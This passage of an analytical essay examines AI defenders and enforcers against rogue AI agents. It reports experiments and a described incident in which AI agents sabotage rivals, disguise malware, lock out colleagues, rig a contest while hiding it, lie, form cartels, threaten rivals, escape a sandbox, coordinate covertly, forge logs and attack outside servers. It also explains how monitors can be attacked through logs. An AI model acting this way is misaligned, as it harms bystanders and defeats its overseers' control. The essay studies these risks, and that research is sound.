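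The removal of PlugX is the best documented of these operations. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used this malware to steal information from thousands of computers. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled the infected machines, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX already contained a command to delete itself, which anyone in control of the server could send.

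The FBI first tested the command and found that it didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents, according to the Justice Department. It then obtained nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025, and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Elsewhere, the operation covered ten countries under a separate legal framework and sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

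Seizing the server made most of the hunters' worrying traits unnecessary. The police didn't have to search the internet for infected machines, because the machines contacted the server. They didn't have to break into machines or spread a program between them. The removal used hardly any computing power. They didn't need to hurry, since the hackers could no longer use that server to send new instructions. Sixteen months passed between Sekoia's discovery and the last warrant's expiry, whereas Welchia had followed Blaster within about a week.

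The court order stood in for the owners' permission, which the police could hardly have obtained in advance because most owners didn't know they had PlugX. The warrants named a particular piece of malware and expired on a fixed date. An expiry date is a useful constraint on an enforcer because nobody has to decide to restore the limits after the emergency, and officials who want to continue have to ask the court again.

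The operation kept one of the four traits, secrecy. The court let the Justice Department delay telling the public until January, according to The Record, about five months after the first warrant. Internet providers then notified the owners. But a judge knew about this secrecy, and unlike Hajime's, it ended.

An earlier operation against Russian military intelligence went a little further. The hackers were using a network of home and office routers infected with malware called Moobot. According to the Justice Department, the authorised operation used Moobot itself to copy and delete stolen and malicious files. It also changed the routers' firewall rules to keep the hackers out until the owners could act, and owners could undo the change. It temporarily collected routing information, but not the content of messages, to see whether the Russians were trying to interfere with the operation. Here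 the possibility of a Russian response did lead to more surveillance of bystanders' routers, but within limits the court had approved.

Most of this depended on the malware obeying a central server. Hajime's copies passed instructions among themselves, so there was no server to seize. A rogue lineage might be harder still to stop, because its members could act without instructions. Operators might find another shared dependency, such as a payment account or a model supplier. Otherwise they would have to deal with each machine separately. They could still ask a court for permission, but the warrant would authorise a break-in instead of making one unnecessary, and a judge would have to decide how much damage was acceptable while the copies were spreading.

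The operations have also grown, from hundreds of servers in 2021 to more than 4,000 computers in 2024 and 2025. Each success may make the next request easier to grant. So far, though, the police have used only narrow commands that they tested first, and have had little reason to do otherwise given their opponents' methods.

### Security software and the outage of July 2024

Computer owners buy most of the software that hunts malware today, so it meets Bontchev's requirement that such programs be invited. It does not need to hide from the owner or take over strangers' machines, but it can still do enormous damage.

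CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches for intruders. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor nearly everything and where malware has trouble switching it off. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. Falcon tried to read data that wasn't there, and because it was running in the kernel, the error crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the file disabled 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so people had to repair them one at a time.

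Nobody intended any harm and no attacker was involved that day, but attackers had a lot to do with why the software was so powerful and updated so often. Security companies put their software in the kernel partly because malware had gone there, and they send out frequent updates because attackers keep changing their methods. In 1994 Bontchev described a new version of a virus scanner every month or so as a heavy burden for a company's technicians. By 2024 CrowdStrike was sending out files like the faulty one several times a day, roughly a hundred times as often.

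This is better evidence of convergence in speed than anything in the history of Welchia or the vigilantes, because the same industry became faster over three decades of fighting opponents who also became faster. Some of the change would have happened anyway, since the internet made updates cheap to distribute, and ordinary programs such as web browsers now update themselves far more often too. The similarity is also limited to speed and depth of access. CrowdStrike caused its collateral damage by mistake, not because it was willing to accept such damage to catch more intruders.

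With an AI enforcer, the distinction might matter less to bystanders than to a court. As with the raids in Iraq, a faster pace means more mistakes even if each action is as careful as before. Software adds another danger because a single bad update can reach every machine at once. More speed therefore calls for more testing or a slower rollout.

After sending the faulty file to all its customers at once, CrowdStrike slowed down. It promised to release such files in stages and to let customers choose when to receive them. Pressure from customers, regulators and lawsuits gave it strong reasons to accept the delay. The victims of an anonymous vigilante could never have applied that pressure. But a customer who waits a day for others to try an update also goes without its protection for that day. The Navy was still testing its patch when Welchia arrived.

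## Experiments with AI agents in conflict

The programs that people released against Blaster and Mirai couldn't change unless somebody rewrote them. An AI agent can change its behaviour mid-task, so it could start using stealth or tolerating collateral damage during a fight without anyone deciding that it should. Researchers have begun to set agents against one another in controlled experiments. None seems to have involved an enforcer hunting a rogue lineage yet, but several test part of the convergence claim.

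### Three agents on one server

The experiment with self-replicating malware that SecurityWeek reported comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026. Researchers gave three copies of one Claude model a virtual machine each and asked them to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. These tasks were incompatible, and at first none of the agents knew about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model. They got the idea from behaviour they had seen when people used the models for real work.

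Every model quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose. The mistake is easy to make, because a Go agent that installs its version and finds the TypeScript version running ten minutes later has lost its work and doesn't know why. When it restores its own version, it does the same thing to the TypeScript agent. The agents began to sabotage one another by disabling each other's accounts, writing scripts that kept finding and stopping rival programs, and installing malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Anthropic describes the malware as self-replicating and increasingly aggressive.

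Some of the disguises were fairly subtle. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's guard script would leave it alone. A copy of Opus 4.8 gave its script a harmless-looking name because a rival could find and stop it by name. Each of these agents was hunting its rivals while they hunted it, so the hunters had a reason to hide as well as to detect.

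An agent could also lock the others out of the shared machine. A copy of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered this and weighed the harm it might do to "real colleagues" against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. The agent was still counting the harm to others, but it now had more at stake. In the worked example of a contest with restraint, higher stakes lead to as much damage as ignoring the harm.

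Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to carry on, and by truce if all three agreed on a settlement. The remaining runs hadn't settled after four hours. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or hadn't settled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

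Truces became possible when agents worked out that the others had different instructions and weren't hostile. In many of these runs, the agents removed their malicious code, left notes apologising for it and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that it had "behaved badly". But runs that ended in a truce weren't always peaceful. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated.

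Anthropic suspects that two things affect whether agents can settle a conflict by themselves. One is whether a model considers the other agents' goals and likely reactions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this, and they behaved worst. The other is how a model handles autonomy, because people want agents that finish their work unsupervised but also stop and ask when their instructions conflict. Anthropic doesn't expect more capable models to solve the problem, since they can also use force more quickly.

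In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a performance contest between the three versions of the program. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. The losers conceded gracefully under rules the agents had made up, and so abandoned what their users had asked for.

### What the turf war lacks

The experiment had no enforcer and no rogue AI. All three agents had legitimate jobs, and nobody had told them to hunt anything. They were also copies of one model, so they were alike before the conflict began. In another Anthropic test of such copies, 18 of the 30 agents that started work on the same game at the same time gave their code branch the same name. The turf war therefore can't show that opponents grow more alike.

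It is better evidence that conflict can bring out the traits in an agent that wasn't showing them. Agents that started by translating a program were soon disguising scripts and disabling accounts. Nobody had rewritten them or bred them from the most aggressive agents of an earlier round, so the change came from learning. But each run started afresh, so the traits could not build up over generations or carry over into the next task.

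The hostility also rested on a misunderstanding, whereas enforcers and a rogue lineage really would have incompatible goals. For the enforcers' operators, a truce might be a failure, and an enforcer that let some copies survive because they had won a fair contest would be close to changing sides. Mythos 5's many truces suggest that it would be a good colleague, but they are weak evidence that it would be a restrained enforcer, because it might just stop hunting the rogue copies.

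The turf war is a better model of a fight between enforcers. Suppose two governments each send an enforcer to the same hacked server, with orders to take control and keep everyone else out. Each enforcer would find an unknown program with hacking tools undoing its work, and could easily mistake it for rogue AI. To avoid similar cases of mistaken identity, Rhodesian commanders kept their other forces out of areas where the Selous Scouts operated. Enforcers with different owners would need a way to recognise each other, which rogue copies would have a strong incentive to fake.

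Competition can also do damage without sabotage. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. None gained an advantage, because they were all equally fast. Enforcers racing one another to the same infected machines could also overload a network, as Welchia did.

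### Rules that evolve against an opponent

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, studied selection over 30 generations without retraining any model. Their agents followed a constitution, a short list of plain-language rules in order of priority. A language model proposed changes to the list, and the researchers kept the versions that did best against the other side's current rules.

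In one game, two teams of three agents gathered materials for building projects on an eight-by-eight board. They could also attack and steal, and they couldn't see who belonged to which team. The defenders followed rules that an earlier project had evolved for cooperation, such as depositing needed materials at once and not attacking unless attacked. The attackers' first rule was to sabotage their opponents, and the researchers selected attackers by how far they outscored the defenders. The score combined building progress, survival and a penalty for harming teammates.

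The attackers never caught up with the defenders, even though the defenders' rules never changed. The attackers trailed by 0.27 points on average. They came within 0.08 in the tenth generation, but by the last generation they were slightly further behind than at the start. This looks like good evidence that a restrained defender can hold out against an opponent that keeps adapting.

But the same defenders did much worse when the researchers evolved attackers that were rewarded only for lowering the defenders' score, not for building. In the longest of these runs, at 60 generations, the defenders' score fell as low as 0.08, compared with at least 0.54 in the reported generations of the first experiment. The researchers also wrote a simple program of about 20 lines that walked to the nearest opponent and attacked, and it killed every defender by the eighth turn. The defenders' fixed rules were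 therefore good enough against a rival trying to outdo them but failed against an attacker designed only to destroy them. A rogue lineage that steals processors and otherwise avoids trouble would be more like the rival, while one that hunts enforcers would be more like the 20-line program.

Letting the defenders evolve didn't help them against the attackers that were trying to outscore them.

| Defenders | Conditions | Attackers' lead in the last generation |
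|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Standard game | −0.36 |
| Fixed rules | Lone attacks rarely succeed | −0.40 |
| Evolving rules | Standard game | +0.19 |
| Evolving rules | Both teams can see everyone's actions | +0.27 |
| Evolving rules | Only the attackers can see everyone's actions | +0.42 |

In the standard game, defenders whose rules evolved finished with a score of 0.19, compared with 0.57 for defenders whose rules stayed the same. This may be because the researchers selected the evolving defenders for their lead over the attackers, so hurting the other team counted as much as building. It isn't clear from the scores whether the defenders began to attack and steal. Each result also comes from a single run, with only two test games for each set of rules, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, this is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether a defender gains by adapting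 to its attacker.

Changing the success rates of attacks helped the defenders more than changing the defenders' rules. When the researchers cut the success rate of a lone attack from 25% to 5%, and raised it to 60% for an attacker with a teammate next to the target, the attackers rarely managed to coordinate, and their average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66. Operators could similarly make it harder for a single rogue copy to do damage, for example by requiring two separate systems to approve a payment.

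The researchers had first scored each team only on its own results, and no arms race developed. The attackers became a second team of builders. This suggests that scoring enforcers by how many machines work properly, rather than by how many copies they remove, could reduce the pressure on them. They would still have to deal with rogue copies, but harming a machine to remove one would count against them.

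The paper's other game did produce something like convergence. Players could put money into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied and divided equally. Cooperators gave generously and paid to punish players who didn't, while free-riders gave little and lied about it. Over the 30 generations, the cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free-riders' from 0.18 to 0.78. Apparently the free-riders had to learn to contribute enough to avoid punishment, so the rule-breakers moved towards the enforcers. But the score doesn't measure contributions directly. The paper's formula caps it at 0.8 in this game, although one run reached 0.82, so two rather different strategies could both score near the maximum.

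### Programs that fight for memory

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share one simulated memory and try to crash each other. In each round the model wrote and modified many programs, and the researchers kept the one that did best against the winners of earlier rounds. They ran this process 96 times, starting from a different human-written program each time.

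Later winners were better all-rounders than early ones, winning or drawing more often against 317 human-written programs they hadn't faced before. Their results also grew more alike across the 96 runs, though their code didn't. The researchers describe this as convergence in behaviour, but the effect was weak and visible only in statistics over many runs.

The Core War programs that grew alike came from separate runs and never faced each other, so they didn't become alike by fighting one another. They were more like insects and mammals, which evolved eyes independently. Every program in the game also has the same goal, to survive while destroying the others. There are no bystanders, and a program gains nothing from restraint.

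The best programs do hint at one way enforcers might change. They started many threads (parallel strands of the same program) because a rival had to stop every thread to win. A rogue lineage is hard to remove for the same reason. If it fought back, an enforcer with many copies would last longer than one running in a single place, so operators who had forbidden their enforcers to copy themselves would have a reason to reconsider.

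The researchers also tried requiring each new program to beat only the previous winner. This often produced cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Testing each new program against up to ten earlier winners reduced these cycles by 77%. An operator who tested every new enforcer against an archive of captured rogue copies might avoid rediscovering old tactics.

Opponents can also change each other a great deal and still remain different. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained four defenders against an attacker that sent units down a board. After 500 games, the attacker shielded strong units behind tough ones or attacked on two sides in more than nine games out of ten, and the defenders had learned to spread out and concentrate their fire. Defenders trained against an attacker that acted at random spread out in only 13% of games, compared with 93% for those trained against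 the learning attacker, so the conflict had caused most of the change. However, the rules gave the two sides completely different moves, so they could hardly have grown alike, and the agents weren't language models.

### Competing for customers

Some agents compete for an audience's approval without attacking each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. In each contest, 20 simulated people chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the one most of them preferred. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

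The increases were mostly small in absolute terms, though large in relative ones. After the researchers trained one model, Llama, on customers' comments as well as their choices, it won 56% of its sales contests against its untrained version. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. El and Zou's abstract reports this as a 14% rise alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but in their results that gain came from a different training method. The biggest change was in social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for the other model, Qwen, but fell for Llama.

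Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, also 56%, so the simulated customers were a fair guide to who would win. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with simulated people described by facts such as age and income instead of by life story. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

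Enforcers might face a contest like the one these models were in, although the models weren't coming to resemble an enemy. If several companies sold enforcers and governments bought whichever had the best monthly reports, enforcers that exaggerated their removals could sell better. Operators would then have software that hid its failures from them, even though it hadn't learned to do so from a rogue AI.

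Anthropic's experience with a business simulation is closer to the convergence claim, because a model trained to resist hostile agents began, in effect, to behave like one. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing vending machines and try to make the most money. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic introduced training to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed this training and training in business skills.

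Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared. Because Anthropic dropped both parts of the training together, the change doesn't show how much of the misbehaviour came from preparing for hostile agents and how much from learning to do business. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, reports no deception or power-seeking, but it found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic reports much less misaligned behaviour than in Opus 4.7 across its wider tests.

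This is evidence against the premise that loosened constraints stay loose. Anthropic noticed what its redesign had done and reversed it in a later model. But nobody was attacking the company at the time, and the reversal had drawbacks. Opus 4.8 did much worse in the business simulation than the previous Opus and Sonnet models. A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, reports some loss of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and gives the missing training as the likely cause. A rogue copy could leave instructions for enforcers on any machine it had occupied, so they would meet such attacks constantly and their operators would find it hard to leave that training out.

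### Whether restraint lost

| Experiment | What appeared | Route | How restraint did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's turf war | Disguise, lockouts, sabotage | Learning | Lost whenever one agent forced the issue or the others gave up |
| Grid game with evolving rules | Strong attackers; defenders' traits not reported | Selection | Held against rivals, collapsed against pure attackers |
| Core War | Many parallel threads | Selection | Not tested |
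| Hill's board game | Team tactics | Learning | Not tested |
| *Moloch's Bargain* | More dishonesty in most cases | Selection | Lost slightly more often than it won |
| Vending-Bench | Lying, threats, cartels | Redesign | Opus 4.8 earned less |

The clearest case of a more generous agent winning also comes from the vending machine tests. Anthropic's Opus 5, released after Opus 4.8, paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The two models differ in many ways besides their attitude to refunds, so GPT-5.6 Sol may just be better at running a business. But it could evidently afford the refunds, and an enforcer that is good enough at its main job may likewise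 be able to show restraint towards bystanders and still succeed.

Restraint is hard to judge in these experiments partly because most of them record only who won. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest between 22 attacking and 21 defending set-ups that also tested whether each defender still gave helpful answers to ordinary requests. A defender that refuses every request is very secure but useless. A test of enforcers could similarly report both the share of rogue copies removed and the share of healthy machines still working.

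The same contest gives some reason to doubt that redesigning a defender changes much. The 21 kinds of attack ranked in nearly the same order of success against the plainest defender as against the other 20 defenders (rank correlation 0.95). Defenders did differ in how often they lost, by up to 24 percentage points after the organisers excluded two that kept crashing. But they shared most of their weak points, and an operator might do more good by removing those from the environment than by building a more aggressive defender.

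Most newer tests also keep one side fixed. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), teams of language-model defenders guard an area with four gates. Every team faces the same intruders, which makes the comparison between teams fair but means the intruders can't evolve in response to a better defence. *ACEA* (2026) similarly criticises earlier research on automated attacks because the defender stays the same or changes only occasionally. Several projects do evolve attackers and defenders together, but mostly the attacker tries to get harmful answers out of a model and the model tries to refuse, so the two sides again need different skills.

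Work on cyber defence is further from the question. *COHORT* (2026) notes that defensive agents mostly work in abstract simulators or carry out prepared responses to an attack. Neither gives an agent much opportunity to harm a stranger's computer, so these tests would not show whether a defender had stopped avoiding harm to bystanders. *RvB* (2026), on games between attacking and defending agents, argues that the aim should be a more secure system rather than victory for either side. Scoring agents on the system's security might remove some of the incentive to escalate, as scoring each team on its own results did in the grid game.

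Researchers usually gave the two sides equal resources. The agents in the turf war were identical, and both teams in the grid game had three members and equivalent projects. Vermeer's main hope for a constrained enforcer was that it would have far more computing power than its target, which an even contest can't test. The perimeter test comes closer, since some defenders ran on a much stronger model than the intruders, which always used a cheap one. To test Vermeer's hope properly, researchers would have to increase a restrained defender's advantage until it stopped losing to an unrestrained attacker.

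## AI defence against AI agents in practice, 2025–2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of the model repository Hugging Face. The company used AI to detect the intrusion and to work out what the agents had done. This is the best-documented case so far of people using one AI system against another outside a test. The defenders didn't know at the time whose agents they were facing.

### The breach from the defenders' side

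According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets. A malicious dataset made one of the company's servers run the agents' commands. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face was already using language models to separate real signs of trouble from noise in its security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents read more than 17,000 recorded actions, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and distinguish real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days and let it match the attackers' speed.

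The team had first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, but the guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The guardrails couldn't distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) names Anthropic's Mythos instead, but Forlini was working from Hugging Face's own later report and is probably right.

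The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Zhou and Freeman used the same model to spread across simulated Android devices, so its weights have now been used for both defence and attack.

The AI did the reading and sorting while staff worked around the clock on the response. The company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the credentials. It then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

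The claim to have matched the attackers' speed therefore applies only to reading the logs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents went from one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, on 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face says it detected the attack the following week. The defenders also may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack, because many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July and outside investigators couldn't establish why.

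### What the attackers turned out to be

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents that had attacked Hugging Face were its own. No humans had initiated the attack, though Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had thought his company caught it before "the initiating humans" became involved (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off, and had escaped from an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that only its own staff used.

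OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had worked out how to leave one another messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Hugging Face had believed they were after the test's solutions.

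Hugging Face changed its tools without knowing who was attacking it or why. Unlike the officials in RAND's exercise, it did not need to find out first, because the obstacle was in its own tools and would have been there whoever the attacker was.

The agents also seem to have been fairly careful to avoid damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Forlini that the agents issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems as a dry run, which simulates the command without carrying it out. An attacker can also use a dry run to learn whether the system would allow the command, so caution isn't the only explanation. If the agents were being cautious, a defender that grew more like them would have become gentler.

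The agents were less restrained about hiding. Wijk and colleagues describe agents researching how to edit or delete their own records because they thought the scoring system would read them. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small. The agents also encrypted what they sent to Hugging Face's servers, and the company used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of it. The defenders got better at reading the encrypted material and had no reason to hide anything themselves.

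### Whether this was convergence

Hugging Face dropped one constraint, a limit on the data its AI tools would analyse. The companies that sold the tools had set that limit, and it didn't govern how Hugging Face treated other people. The defenders read their own logs on their own computers, and GLM-5.2 didn't attack anything, even without the guardrails.

The case does support part of the argument for matching a rogue AI. A constraint made the defenders less effective, and they removed it within days. They don't plan to go back, since Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident. But removing the constraint made the defenders more like the agents only in speed, if at all.

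Delangue told Forlini that attackers respect no guardrails and that "defenders need the same capabilities". Taken literally, this would mean enforcers that can break into systems. Hugging Face needed only a model that would read malicious code, not one that would write and use it. Delangue also has an interest in the conclusion, because his business is built on open models. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face takes a milder position and denies that the episode is an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

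Hugging Face's retrieval of some of the agents' logs could be a sign of something closer to convergence. The logs were on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, which a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. The summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the company retrieved the logs in a "counter-intervention" but doesn't explain how.

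If Modal or its customer handed over the logs, this was ordinary cooperation. If Hugging Face's staff went in through the opening the agents had used, they too entered someone else's machine without permission, though with much better justification. The second case is only a possibility, but it shows how small the first step toward resembling the agents could be, because the logs would have been very useful and the opening already existed.

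### OpenAI's hunt through its own systems

OpenAI had complete authority over its own research systems but was slow to find and remove the same agents there. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had taken administrator control of a system that supplies software packages. They took the system offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again. OpenAI stopped the test only after another alert on 19 July, about three weeks after the first.

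Software that stopped any test after an alert like the one on 27 June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. To judge whether software should make this decision instead of staff, OpenAI would also need to know how many harmless tests it would have stopped.

On 20 July, responders shut down six programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 stores of files they had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. The agents had also left behind key material and code that were harder to notice. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had already found these and used them to regain administrator access, although nobody had copied the first agents and the second model hadn't learned from them in training. An enforcer that deleted every copy of a rogue lineage but left the lineage's files in place could have the same problem.

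OpenAI then cut off its test environment's outgoing network access, removed the package system from it, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Four days later it found and shut down one more version. These measures were drastic, but OpenAI took them on its own systems and bore the disruption itself, unlike an operator running an enforcer on strangers' machines.

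### Guardrails for vetted defenders

Hugging Face ran into guardrails that a developer had made strict on purpose. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that people could get round Fable's cyber guardrails. Anthropic released the models again on 30 June with stronger guardrails. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as admitting that it had deliberately set its classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests, to block some "likely benign" requests. A request containing a log full of attack commands would not look clearly safe enough to get through.

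Conflict can also tighten constraints. Officials worried about attackers pushed a developer to tighten its guardrails, and within two weeks Hugging Face was using another model. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, argued that American companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) concludes more narrowly that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool that worked. He wants policymakers to test whether American models are useful to working defenders instead of assuming they are.

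Trusted-access programmes, such as OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, are a compromise. A developer checks who an organisation is and what it does, then lets it use a model for security work that the developer would not allow for an ordinary customer. The guardrails then depend partly on who is asking, so the developer can treat an investigator and an attacker differently even when they send exactly the same text.

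This loosening is easier to reverse than Hugging Face's. A developer can close an account and keep records of what the customer asked for, whereas nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a defender has already downloaded. But a developer can help only the defenders it has already vetted, and Hugging Face needed help at short notice. Smaller companies may not apply until they are under attack. Bontchev's signed invitations had the same weakness.

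A trusted account would also be worth stealing. On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in one public dataset and posted them for the other agents to use. If any of these credentials had belonged to a vetted defender at an AI company, the agents might also have gained access to a model with fewer guardrails, which would be capture.

### Tools that monitor and quarantine agents

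Most of the new defensive products watch a company's own agents. On 28 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced an open-source platform for monitoring agents and potentially cutting them off from other systems. More than 100 other companies took part, according to Bomey and Sabin. The announcement followed a report that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents, when the public had heard of only dozens.

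According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, JetStream Security sells software that keeps a plan of every agent a company runs and what each is for. It compares the agents' reasoning and messages with approved behaviour, then allows or blocks their actions. If an agent that schedules flights tries to order computers, the software can isolate that agent and restart it while the others keep working. Jared Phipps, a co-founder, says a misbehaving agent is usually stuck in a loop and wasting money, not planning an attack.

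| Defence | What the software does | Who decides on action | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Sorts alerts and analyses logs | Staff | Analysis in hours; alerts now reach a person in minutes |
| OpenAI, June and July 2026 | Raises alerts | Staff | Test stopped about three weeks after the first alert |
| JetStream | Blocks, isolates and restarts agents | Software, within rules the company sets | Not reported |
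| HelpAG, a security company in the UAE | More than 20 agents do security work, with other agents supervising | A human has final accountability | Not reported |
| Nvidia's platform | Monitors agents and may quarantine them | Not reported | Not reported |

Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) describes HelpAG's arrangement, which shows why the third column is hard to fill in. A person accountable for twenty agents may not have approved any particular action. They might review a sample the next morning, or hear about an action only if somebody complains. Vendors can therefore truthfully promise human accountability even if people no longer approve the agents' actions.

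Vendors have reasons to emphasise speed. Kent Breaux of the security company Proofpoint told the newspaper that attackers can now find a flaw and use it within 90 seconds, and that "you can't react when something's working at machine speed". Most buyers can't react nearly that fast. IT Brew cites a survey by WanAware, a monitoring company, in which nine in ten IT managers thought they could root out a rogue agent but only 26% thought they could measure its impact within minutes. Buyers who let a tool act before anyone can measure that impact are relying partly on trust.

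The monitors are also exposed to the agents they watch. Connor Tabarrok, of the safety evaluation company Equistamp, told IT Brew that a monitor can be attacked through the logs it reads. The forged records in the OpenAI case are a mild example, though the agents meant them for a scoring system rather than a monitor. Wijk and colleagues had to review over a thousand very long records in a short time, so they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Defenders who rely on AI to keep up may have to accept mistakes they can't check for.

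All these tools operate only on systems whose owners installed them, so none pursues a rogue agent onto somebody else's computer. They could still come into conflict if companies let their agents work together, and Anthropic's turf-war agents readily mistook colleagues for saboteurs. But a quarantine tool that makes this mistake can, at worst, stop agents within its owner's systems.

### Incidents and government plans in autumn 2026

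In July the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent, and soon afterwards it found a new version aimed at companies' trained models. According to Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, Reuters reported in November that a hacking group linked to Kazakhstan had used Hermes, an open-source framework for AI agents, to automate the theft of more than 2,000 documents from government bodies in Tajikistan. People were directing these agents, so they weren't rogue AI, but a defender would see much the same activity on its network from a rogue agent.

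Governments mostly responded with plans to find flaws and share information. In October, the British government said two pilot projects using AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems and that it would expand the work, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. The government also thinks a serious incident with AI agents could move too fast for its existing emergency arrangements, and AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are helping to design a response. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the plan also includes changes to legislation.

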